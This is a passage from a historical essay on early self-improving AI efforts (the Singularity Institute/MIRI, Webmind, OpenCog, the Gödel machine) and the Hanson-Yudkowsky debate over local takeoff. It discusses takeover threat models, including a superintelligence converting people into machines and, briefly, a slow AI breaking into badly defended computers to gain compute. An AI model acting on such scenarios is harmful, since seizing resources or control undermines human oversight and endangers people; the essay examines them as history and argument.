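By 2011 the institute was spending at the top of the range that Yudkowsky's budget from 2000 had set for its short-term stage, and it had nobody writing Flare or Aicore. It spent $3.6 million over the four years in the table, about a third of what he had wanted for the middle stage. From 2010 to 2024 it spent about $53 million, roughly half the minimum for the final stage, and it never spent as much as $10 million in a single year.

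Lack of money is still a poor explanation for why the institute didn't build anything. In 2000 Yudkowsky was willing to start with $30,000. In 2011 his colleagues told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They said a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and team.

The institute spent its money on LessWrong, the visiting fellows, and the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that it ran from 2006, first at Stanford, and that attracted about 1,000 people by 2011. For a time it also backed OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. The AI work that Yudkowsky considered central was much smaller. In the discussion of the 2011 analysis, one commenter described it as a separate operation consisting of Yudkowsky and Marcello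 Herreshoff, a younger mathematician who worked with him in the summers.

Yudkowsky didn't think the team needed more equipment. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he described meeting the head of a corporate AGI project who had better credentials than he did, lots of computing power and probably three times his pay. Yudkowsky thought the man was wrong to rush into writing code without a theory precise enough for stable self-improvement.

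### From programmers to mathematicians

Late in 2002, Yudkowsky resolved not to build an AI until he positively knew that it was safe. He now needed a theory that guaranteed a program could rewrite itself many times and keep the same goal. In 2004 he called that part relatively straightforward in theory, but by 2011 he told an interviewer that he didn't know how to do it.

The obstacle comes from logic. Suppose a program adopts a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will behave well, and the new version will act only after proving that the action is safe. To approve the new version, the old one has to infer that an action is safe from the fact that the new version can prove it is safe.

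If both versions reason by the same rules, Löb's theorem (1955) blocks this step. A consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The old version would therefore have to prove for itself that each of its successor's actions was safe, and if it could do that, there would be little reason to build a smarter successor.

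This problem doesn't arise for a program that tests its changes, as Eurisko did. Yudkowsky wanted proof because he didn't trust tests to carry over to a much more powerful system. He told the interviewer that he still aimed to finish the theory, implement it and run the AI. First he had to write a book on rationality, and then he probably needed at least a year to study mathematics.

The Singularity Institute had also been changing its stated purpose. In 2007 it added fostering a research community, and in 2010 it replaced developing a safe AGI with developing "the theory and particulars" of one. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the institute proposed to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, find recruits at mathematics and programming contests, and improve how it was run. The plan included no project to write a seed AI. If donations grew by $500,000 a year, the institute would hire two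 more researchers. It was telling applicants that it wanted breadth in mathematics rather than skill at coding.

Karnofsky wrote in a post for GiveWell (2010) that he didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In the 2011 interview he told the staff that he accepted many of their controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could threaten human survival, but he doubted that they had the right team. They had done little that many others had tried and failed to do, and he suggested they prove themselves by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software.

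The staff mostly disagreed. They said they had changed direction a lot, and that Flare, for example, could have been impressive if Yudkowsky hadn't decided it was the wrong problem. They also worried that publishing anything useful for building AGI might help someone build an unfriendly one first.

This was a reasonable worry, but acting on it removed an important check on the work. Under the plan of 2000, customers would have been using Aicore within a few years and would have said so if it didn't work. When a private team keeps its methods secret and postpones its code, donors have to judge it by its arguments and its supporters. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as supporters. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had gone around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and hadn't found one.

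In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought the case for funding it skipped important steps and made major unjustified assumptions, and he no longer believed his objections came from a layman's misunderstanding. One objection was that the institute had neglected AI designed as a tool. Such an AI would work out an answer, show it to people and leave them to act on it, much as a map program does when it suggests a route. If tools like this are good enough, nobody needs to build a Friendly seed AI.

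Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, still wanted to assemble a team. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post from June 2012, he wrote that it wasn't obvious the institute should host one, but that preparing to do so would be useful in any case. He wanted "superhero mathematicians" who were able enough to win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and who were altruistic, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. They had to be trustworthy because most of the work would be on AI designs that could be dangerous in other hands, and he didn't want Google or a hedge fund to hire them away.

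Muehlhauser admitted that the number of such people on Earth might be "very close to 0". He proposed to find people with the mathematical ability, train them in the rest, and try out the best for three months. One commenter said the plan seemed to call for one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch his mistakes. The commenter thought the institute shouldn't build the team if it couldn't find a second such thinker. Uncaught mistakes are a real risk in very small groups, and more mathematical talent doesn't obviously reduce it.

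### "Just go do it"

The institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012. The following month Singularity University, a separate organization, announced that it had acquired the Summit. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It held three more workshops by September.

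That October Karnofsky came to ask Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what they were doing and why. He brought two AI researchers, Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published a few months later, Yudkowsky says that civilization wasn't handling the problem of Friendly AI on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it".

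He no longer insisted that the AI come out of "MIRI's basement", but he said it had to come from a project that cared far more about safety than any existing one, and had done so from the start. He had little hope that handing a set of results to a careless AGI project thirty years later would make its AI safe.

Muehlhauser had other reasons for turning to mathematics. Nobody else was doing the technical work, and he thought some questions of strategy would become clear only to people trying to design a system. Technical problems also attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and got a better reception from universities. Other groups had taken over much of the community work. He guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from anything he would have designed for safety.

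Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that safety had to be built in from the beginning. Amodei described a vision system that Google might build within ten or twenty years, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody fully understood, and asked whether Yudkowsky would accept it as part of a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as it only supplied information about the world. He was much more nervous about parts that chose actions, especially those that chose changes to the system's own code. The only program he could think of that worked in the way he feared was Eurisko, which thirteen years earlier he had called the best existing example of a seed AI.

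Yudkowsky explained why testing didn't reassure him. If he drew from the same barrel a thousand times without a failure, he would trust the next draw to fail less than one time in a thousand. But a program that has succeeded in ten thousand simulations and then acts in the real world is drawing from a different barrel, and a superintelligent one would operate under conditions nobody had been able to test. Steinhardt answered that a system so fragile would just work badly, and that brains, which don't depend on any single part for their decisions, keep working when they lose pieces. Yudkowsky replied that brains break all the time, and that people can't edit their own code.

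The institute rewrote its purpose again in 2013. Its new purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, by doing research, raising awareness and giving advice. The last activity listed was building such an intelligence "as necessary".

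## 1997–2012: Other small groups that tried to build self-improving systems

While the Singularity Institute moved from programming to mathematics, other people who shared its original belief were writing code. Ben Goertzel, later the institute's director of research, had already led a much larger effort than the institute ever did. In 1997 he left an academic job in Australia and returned to the United States to start Webmind, a company meant to build and sell the first truly intelligent program. At one point it had a staff of 130.

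### Webmind

Goertzel pictured a mind as a huge population of small programs, or "agents", that find patterns in one another and create new agents. In the Webmind AI Engine, some agents made loose associations, others reasoned from them, and others produced new concepts through a process modeled on natural selection. When the system was processing news stories, for example, one agent might link strikes with oil prices, and a reasoning agent might check whether prices usually rise after a strike. Goertzel wanted the program to spread across many computers and eventually turn the internet into a "global brain".

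In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), Goertzel planned to leave self-improvement until late. His team would first build a program that people could talk to and teach. They would then teach it about programming, and it would practice by writing and improving simple programs. Once it had enough experience of software, mathematics and AI, it would start to improve itself. He expected it to take a few years from then to reach superhuman intelligence. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted self-modification to start much earlier and help produce the first fairly intelligent AI. Goertzel had thought about this a lot and saw no good way to do it. A small program that modifies itself is easy to write but isn't intelligent, and an intelligent one needs so many specialized parts that it is hard for anyone, including the program, to understand and improve.

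The company was always close to running out of money. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay from April 2001, Goertzel recalled that the six founders started in early 1998 with about three months' money from the family of Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. They planned to support themselves by using parts of the unfinished program to predict financial markets. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* attracted some of the newspaper's wealthy readers, and a loan from a friend kept the company going until a small Chicago venture firm invested. One of the firm's partners told potential investors that they would either get very rich or have "a really interesting swindle" to talk about at parties.

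In 1999 Goertzel thought the team was nearly finished, but then it had to rewrite the core of the program. At the end of 2000 he again thought it was nearly finished. A few weeks later the team completed version 0.5, the first in which all the parts worked together. It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it, and it had hundreds of interacting settings that nobody knew how to adjust.

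These two problems made each other worse. If just ten of the settings interact and each has three plausible values, there are 59,049 combinations. Trying them all takes 41 days if each test takes a minute, and almost 34 years if the program is 300 times slower. Goertzel's team reduced the problem by adjusting each part separately and using the results as a starting point, but they couldn't learn from this how the parts would affect one another. The system had more than 750,000 lines of code. One of the company's Brazilian engineers had just rewritten its most important routines in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, and this made Goertzel optimistic again.

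The company had also tried to teach the program language by having it find patterns in text. That didn't work well, so the company turned to databases of grammatical rules written by linguists. Goertzel had similar doubts about a small Israeli rival, Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, which relied on statistical learning instead of "deep cognition". Language models later succeeded with statistical learning, but they needed far more text and compute than either company could have bought.

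In early 2001 an overseas media company that had promised Webmind several million dollars pulled out after eight months of negotiation. A replacement round also partly fell through, and Webmind closed on April 2. When Webmind announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, it said the AI Engine was scheduled for completion in mid-2002. Goertzel wrote the same month that with new funding he could finish a first version in 18 to 24 months, and that it should be able to rewrite its own code a couple of years later.

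He blamed bad luck, poor marketing and a failure to turn the research into products, and wished he had raised enough money at the start to last five years. He thought the engine was three-quarters finished, a figure that measured how much of the design the team had programmed. He compared them to engineers who have built a rocket and run out of money just before putting on the nosecone. But nobody had yet taught the program much, so they didn't know whether the design would produce intelligence.

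Webmind also partly tested Brown's and Yudkowsky's proposals to sell early pieces of an AI to pay for the rest. The company sold software for sorting documents into categories to a Swiss bank's American office and a few internet companies, but this product used only bits of the engine's code and some rules the engine had produced. Customers could tell Goertzel whether the sorting worked, but not whether he was close to a thinking machine. The market predictor was even harder to sell, because so many frauds and deluded people were selling predictions.

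### Novamente, OpenCog and Adaptive AI

Webmind's former employees kept trying. One went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine by himself, which he said would take three months. About a dozen joined Goertzel in planning a company to analyze data on genes, according to the business plan of Cognitive Bioscience (2001). Goertzel also founded Novamente, which continued work on the AI design and supported itself with applied projects. His résumé, *Goertzel CV May 2021*, describes a team of 15 programmers and scientists and two people in sales and marketing. One of Novamente's products, PetBrain, controlled virtual pets in games.

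In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said there were seven years left, though he added that he had meant ten years if people really tried.

In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source project based on Novamente's code. In a blog post, Goertzel (2010) estimated what fast progress would require. He wanted 33 people, including ten to develop the AI, five to make it run well on many machines, and separate teams for robotics and virtual worlds. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, or about $5 million with computers and an office. He expected five years and $25 million to produce an "AGI toddler" that people could teach and study. He thought $10 million to $13 million might be enough if most of the work took place in Brazil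 or China.

The team had few people and little money, but he thought existing computers were powerful enough. He had been refining the same design since about 1996, and estimated that his groups had programmed 40% of it. He admitted that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of a brain's abilities, especially since the programmers had mostly chosen the parts Novamente's customers needed.

This made it very hard to raise money. If a design does little until most of it is in place, a funder can't tell a good design that is 40% complete from a bad one. Goertzel had met several interested people who could afford $10 million, but they wanted more confidence that the design would work. He hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to attract funding, but he needed funding to build it. In 2012 he put OpenCog at "maybe 50% implemented". It never produced the toddler, and its developers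 later started rebuilding it under the name Hyperon.

Peter Voss, another entrepreneur, tried to explain why so few people were working on general intelligence. According to Goertzel in 2001, Voss thought 80% of people in AI didn't want to work on it. Of those who did, 80% had to work on something else to get published or funded, and 80% of the rest had the wrong ideas. That leaves 0.8% of the field, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. These were rough guesses, and people who quoted them could assume they were in the 0.8%. Voss founded a company, Adaptive AI, in 2001 to build a general intelligence. Its main commercial result was SmartAction, which sells software that answers customer-service calls.

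### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a self-improving program that didn't need a big team to write its parts. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he described a program that can rewrite any of its own code, but does so only after proving that the change is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who found a way to make mathematical statements refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

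1. A programmer supplies an initial program for solving problems, which can be quite ordinary, and a numerical goal, such as the total reward the machine expects to earn in future.
2. The programmer also writes down axioms that describe the computer, the initial code, the goal and whatever people know about the machine's surroundings.
3. While the initial program works, a second part, the proof searcher, goes systematically through possible proofs. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now will earn more than continuing to search.
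4. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in the third step can reject a program that earns more than the current one, because the machine might do better by continuing to search. Suppose a machine with 1,000 days left earns 10 points a day and finds a program that would earn 12. Switching takes a day. If the new program has no proof searcher, the machine can't switch again, so it will earn 999 × 12 = 11,988 points. But suppose another 100 days of searching would turn up a program that earns 15 a day. By waiting for that one, the machine would earn 100 × 10 + 899 × 15 = 14,485 points, so it should reject the first program. If the first program keeps the searcher, the machine can run it during those 100 days and then switch again. It would earn 100 × 12 + 898 × 15 = 14,670 points, so it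 should accept.

Because the proof has to allow for later opportunities like this, Schmidhuber could show that the machine never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a bigger one. This guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct, and it covers only improvements whose value the machine can prove.

The Gödel machine had an obvious appeal for a small project. Webmind had needed dozens of people to build its agents, while the Gödel machine can be described in a short paper and can start with almost any program. If a mathematician could find good axioms and a good way to search for proofs, the machine would do the rest. For anyone who thought AI needed insight more than labor, it described exactly what a tiny seed might look like.

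The difficulty is the search for a proof. An alphabet of 64 symbols allows about 10^18 strings of ten symbols. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all, and each additional symbol multiplies the time by 64. Proofs about real programs are much longer than ten symbols. Schmidhuber described his search method as asymptotically optimal, which means roughly that no other method beats it by more than a constant factor as problems get larger. But the constant can be so large that the machine does nothing useful in the lifetime of the universe.

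Even a fast proof searcher would often have no proof to find. A programmer who speeds up a web search engine usually tests the change on real users to learn whether it helps, because no axioms describe those users well enough to prove that it does. Löb's theorem, which slowed work at Yudkowsky's institute, is also a problem here, because the machine in the example has to trust the proofs that its new version will find later.

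In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber acknowledged that practical versions of the Gödel machine did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and initial searcher. Making that choice would require much of the work the design seemed to save. When researchers built a "Darwin Gödel Machine" in 2025, they replaced the proofs with tests.

### What Hall thought was missing

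J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and writer on nanotechnology, asked in 2007 whether half a century of failures meant that unlimited self-improvement was impossible. He saw a common pattern in the failures: programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their designers had chosen, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Research on programs that write programs was strong until about 1980, then almost disappeared.

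He took seriously two further arguments against unlimited self-improvement. The first was that chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and people might have a similar limit. The second was that any system that learns quickly has to make assumptions about what it is likely to find. A program that assumes every trend is a straight line can learn one from just two points, but it will never discover a curve.

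Hall's answer was that a scientific community can get past wrong assumptions that would leave an individual scientist stuck. Its members have different assumptions, and eventually somebody's fit the problem. He saw no upper limit on what science as a whole could learn. He argued that if a machine can match a human scientist, many such machines can work as a scientific community does, so unlimited self-improvement is possible. But he thought a single machine of average human ability might not be enough, and that it would take a community of machines, each about as capable as a research scientist.

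This conclusion is bad news for a small team, especially given Hall's estimates of computing power. He thought that running one human-level mind would take one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, each of which cost millions of dollars and was already in use for other work. On that estimate, a community of 100 would need 100 of them. He also expected computers to get 1,000 times faster for the same price in ten years, after which a single machine could do the work of 1,000 minds. A small group could therefore run its own community if it waited, but better-funded groups could do so sooner.

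Hall expected a slower takeoff than Vinge or Bostrom feared, because it takes years to develop a theory of the mind and more years to turn it into working software. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming has turned out to be one of the things AI does best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay. His argument for a community doesn't depend on that prediction, but it is based only on how people do science, and a machine that could try out very different assumptions by itself might not need a community.

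### Hibbard: open code and public politics

These builders disagreed about methods, but most of them assumed that whoever succeeded first would decide what to build. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the public should decide. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for a 2008 workshop, Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI and the people who control its budget are acting on everyone's behalf, whether they like it or not, and would face an enormous temptation to serve themselves instead. He thought the best protection was to let everyone see the design.

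Hibbard also thought openness would help people find mistakes. He doubted that Yudkowsky could prove that an AI would stay friendly. Shane Legg had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky had replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay the same. Hibbard answered that a machine's intentions are physical, since they are stored in its hardware, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. If no proof is possible, he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws, and if somebody does find a proof, those people should check it too.

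Hibbard found the Singularity Institute's politics puzzling. The institute said that AI had to meet strict conditions or it would be a disaster for humanity, but Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion. Hibbard asked who would enforce the conditions if governments didn't. He wondered whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react and before better-funded competitors could finish. He also couldn't see why the institute put so much effort into publicity if it didn't care what the public thought.

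These were fair questions for such a small project, and Legg pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point the same year. Hibbard had wanted the 2006 Singularity Summit to include a speaker who favored regulating AI without banning it.

One objection to open code is that malicious or incompetent people can use it. Hibbard replied that well-meaning people would have to get ahead of them and use their own AIs to stop the harmful ones. He expected progress to be gradual up to the human level, giving the public time to get used to talking computers and household robots and to start a serious political debate. He thought an AI might then still need years or decades of learning before any intelligence explosion, and that democratic governments, which had more resources than anyone else, could use that time to win the race with an open design.

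His plan therefore depends on a slow takeoff and on governments choosing to compete. It also requires computing power to matter more than the design, which everyone would have. If a desktop computer were enough, as some seed-AI programmers hoped, publishing a working design would be much more dangerous.

Hibbard stayed on good terms with the people he criticized. His web page of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists his critiques of the institute's ideas from 2003 and 2005. In 2012 the institute gave him its prize for the best AGI safety paper at a conference, and he became one of its research associates.

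### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's 2010 budget led to the best-known argument between the builders and the institute. When he complained on his blog about the lack of money for OpenCog, one reader commented that he was glad the project lacked money, because nobody had yet worked out how to make such a system friendly. Many similar comments followed, and Goertzel (2010) answered them on October 29 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

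The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a written argument for this, so he put one together from things that people around the institute had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
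3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people couldn't stop it.
4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AGI had a provably friendly design.

He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but found only the first premise reasonably plausible. Human values had changed many times, and they seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, which he expected to happen gradually. He had no strong opinion about how such a takeoff would end.

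Goertzel also thought that proving an AGI safe was probably impossible. The proof would depend on the current laws of physics, which scientists might revise, and on a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody had. He expected any powerful AGI running on a realistic amount of hardware to be somewhat unpredictable. He preferred to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot servants and develop a theory from how they behaved. People could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect them from dangerous technology.

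Goertzel objected that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely. That is a good answer to the commenters who told him OpenCog would kill everyone, but it doesn't show that he should go ahead, because even a 5% chance of extinction would be a strong reason to wait. His case for going ahead was that people were dying every day of diseases AGI might cure, and he suspected that without AGI some other technology would destroy humanity.

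The economist Robin Hanson agreed with part of this in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, published on Overcoming Bias. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and doubted even more that a small, secretive team could make such a machine safe. But he expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy suddenly, and its values to differ from ours. He saw little point in trying to prevent this any time soon.

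On LessWrong, in the discussion *Ben Goertzel* (2010), some commenters suggested that a superintelligence would gain by cooperating with people. One cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade, because it frees them to do what they do best. Nesov replied that this principle covers only the choice between trading with people and ignoring them, and that a superintelligence would have a third option, turning their bodies and land into more machines. If trading with people is worth 10 to it, ignoring them is worth nothing, and the machines are worth 50, it will choose the machines. This answers the argument from trade, but not Goertzel's main question of whether anyone is likely to build such a superintelligence.

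Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down was harder to answer. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, said he would write a rigorous version. In March 2012, Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) that he was still waiting for it. People kept telling him to read Yudkowsky's blog posts until he saw the argument, and he suspected that no clear argument existed.

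Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, said he had the same complaint and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a careful philosophical paper on the Singularity ten years earlier, instead of leaving it to the philosopher David Chalmers. He offered a new paper he had written with Anna Salamon. Goertzel found it mostly agreeable and not very exciting. It argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, which he had never denied, but it didn't argue that his AI toddler would cause one.

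## 2008–2013: The debate over whether one team could outpace the world

Hanson's doubts in 2010 that one machine in a basement could take over were part of a longer argument with Yudkowsky. They had debated the question in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, briefly in June and then at length in November and December. James Miller, an economist, and Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the Singularity Institute, wrote guest posts. According to LessWrong, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The institute published the blog posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

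Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very fast change. Hanson saw economic history as long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate that came with the first humans, farming and industry. He thought another jump was perhaps overdue and might leave the economy doubling in a week to a month. But he expected the world to speed up more or less together, and doubted there would be a local takeoff, in which one project pulls ahead of everyone else combined. He put the chance that a single hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

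### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the November debate by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It wants to spend millions improving them in private, using each version to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

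Hanson then offered the real case of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco their first mouse, along with linked documents and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century long before most people. If a small team could outrun the world by improving its own tools, his should have had a good chance. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

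Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison between the computer mouse and a self-improving AI. He took it more seriously after reading part of Engelbart's proposal, but he thought he could explain why Engelbart was bound to fail. In his example, Engelbart expects word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their mental effort goes into using the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%, because the rest of the work happens in parts of the brain that his tools can't change. A small team also depends on other people for most of its progress, including chips, electricity and science. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up the total by 0.5%.

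Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the world, but they drew different lessons. Yudkowsky concluded that a team can pull ahead only if it does most of the work behind its progress itself. A machine that does research might make this possible, though a better computer mouse doesn't. For him, the question was whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outgrow human society. Hanson still asked why anyone who didn't believe the UberTool story should believe this one.

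Engelbart's work is a weak test of seed AI because his tools never did any of the inventing. They more closely resemble the programming aids in Yudkowsky's 2000 plan, but that plan relied on giving the aids to an entire industry.

### How much leaks out

Hanson listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. They include the number of competitors, how much they can learn about one another's work, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few more, such as how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

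Hanson thought leaks explained why some past leads had been so much larger than others. Early humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy useful human genes. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because other people could copy them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution and dominated the world for a time, but other countries soon industrialized.

Hanson expected AI to follow this later pattern, and worked through the case he understood best, in which engineers copy human brains into computers. He thought this was likely to succeed before hand-coded AI. Nobody would persuade investors to risk a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success. But once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and the first success would draw enormous investment into the race. Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could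 be much more than a year ahead. He expected most of the later savings to come from many small improvements.

In February 2010 he made the same point about cities. He imagined geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, design a city that people pay trillions of dollars to live in, and spend the money on a war machine. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because cities work well mostly when people get lots of details right. He thought minds, like cities, were too complicated to redesign from scratch in one flash of insight.

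Yudkowsky replied that some leaks would be no use to people. If an AI published a better way to store memories, for example, people couldn't install it in their brains. Other AIs might be able to use it, but he thought AI projects were too different to trade improvements easily. If they did trade, the AIs might all take off together and leave humanity behind. That possibility is a serious reason to worry about safety, but it doesn't involve a single team outpacing the world.

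### Chimpanzees and the genome

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a modest change in design can have enormous effects was the difference between chimpanzees and people. By the figures he used, the two species share 95% of their DNA and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet only humans build cities. The steps in human evolution also didn't seem to get harder. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Homo habilis*, an earlier species, to *Homo erectus*. If evolution, a blind search, could keep improving brains at a steady pace, he argued, an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

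His side has a related argument based on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in 750 megabytes. If 5% of it differs between people and chimpanzees, the difference is about 38 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. At 40 characters a line, 38 megabytes is about 940,000 lines of code, not many more than the 750,000 that Webmind's programmers wrote.

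The small size of the human genome suggests that a few people could type out the design for a mind if they knew it. Finding that design could still take a very long search, as it did for evolution, which tested its designs on vast numbers of living animals. The genome also leaves out everything a person learns in twenty years of growing up, so a team might need few programmers but a lot of compute, and it might have a lot to teach the system.

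Hanson used the chimpanzees as evidence for his own view, since they fell behind when they couldn't copy an innovation. Yudkowsky admitted that they only "lightly" suggested a sudden jump, because a few million years is long enough for many separate improvements, and that the comparison might not apply to AI. But he drew another lesson, more relevant to a small team, from the fact that four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one person and can't do a person's work. He thought a thousand scientists who talk to one another couldn't match one mind that had read everything they had and could connect it all directly. If so, a team's chances can't be judged well by its share of the world's researchers.

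### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky's case centered on the feedback from a program rewriting its own code. He started with an example that fails. Suppose someone takes a program that makes other programs 20% faster and runs it on itself. It can now do more in the same time, so on the next pass it finds slightly more to speed up. Each gain produces only a fifth as much further gain, so the total rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Eurisko was a more interesting example, but it also eventually stopped improving itself.

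Yudkowsky contrasted this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. As the physicists pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, the radiation rose and leveled off several times. Then they pulled it out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Each neutron was now leading to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction would have died away if that number had been 0.9994. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement had a similar multiplication factor, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

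He argued that history is a bad guide to what happens once an AI passes that point. People have used their brains to improve their tools and knowledge, but the brains themselves have hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI that improves its own thinking is more like an investor who starts reinvesting the interest. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests all of it at the same rate.

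Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stop improving or to improve explosively fast. It would improve steadily, at a pace people could follow, only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a narrow target he called a "keyhole". Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's design should count as recursive. He pointed out that many inventions have made further inventions easier, yet the overall growth rate has very rarely changed.

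This argument also doesn't show that a small team would get there first. Yudkowsky still expected programmers to do most of the work until the AI could make large improvements by itself, so the feedback can't help a team reach that point before others do. A government laboratory with ten thousand people might reach it first, and the local takeoff would then happen in that laboratory.

Yudkowsky's case for the small team depended on insight mattering more than labor and on enough compute being easy to get. He suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, though he said he had no real numbers behind this. He also thought a slow AI could rent more computers or break into badly defended ones. He guessed that 10,000 times as much compute might make it work only ten times faster. Changes that would take fifty years on a thousand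 processors would then take five, which would still give other people time to catch up unless the early changes sped up the later ones.

### Knowledge or design

Hanson had worked as a computer researcher for nine years and thought Yudkowsky overrated clever designs. He pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from Eurisko. Lenat moved on to Cyc because he had decided that programs learn slowly when they know little, and he hoped that with enough knowledge a program could read and ask questions on its own. If Lenat was right, a small team with a brilliant design would still lack most of what a mind needs, and the easiest way to get it would be to share a large pool of knowledge that many people had built.

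Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a random string to see what the program could still do. He expected a chess program to play as well as before, but Cyc to be left with little more than some logic and arithmetic. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. Hanson replied that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard and spoke were replaced with a random string. He thought answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from.

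The debate about knowledge combined two questions: whether a mind needs an enormous amount of it, and whether people have to write it in. Language models need the knowledge but learn it from text, so Lenat could be right about the amount even if he was wrong that people have to enter it themselves.

### Copies, hardware and borrowed money

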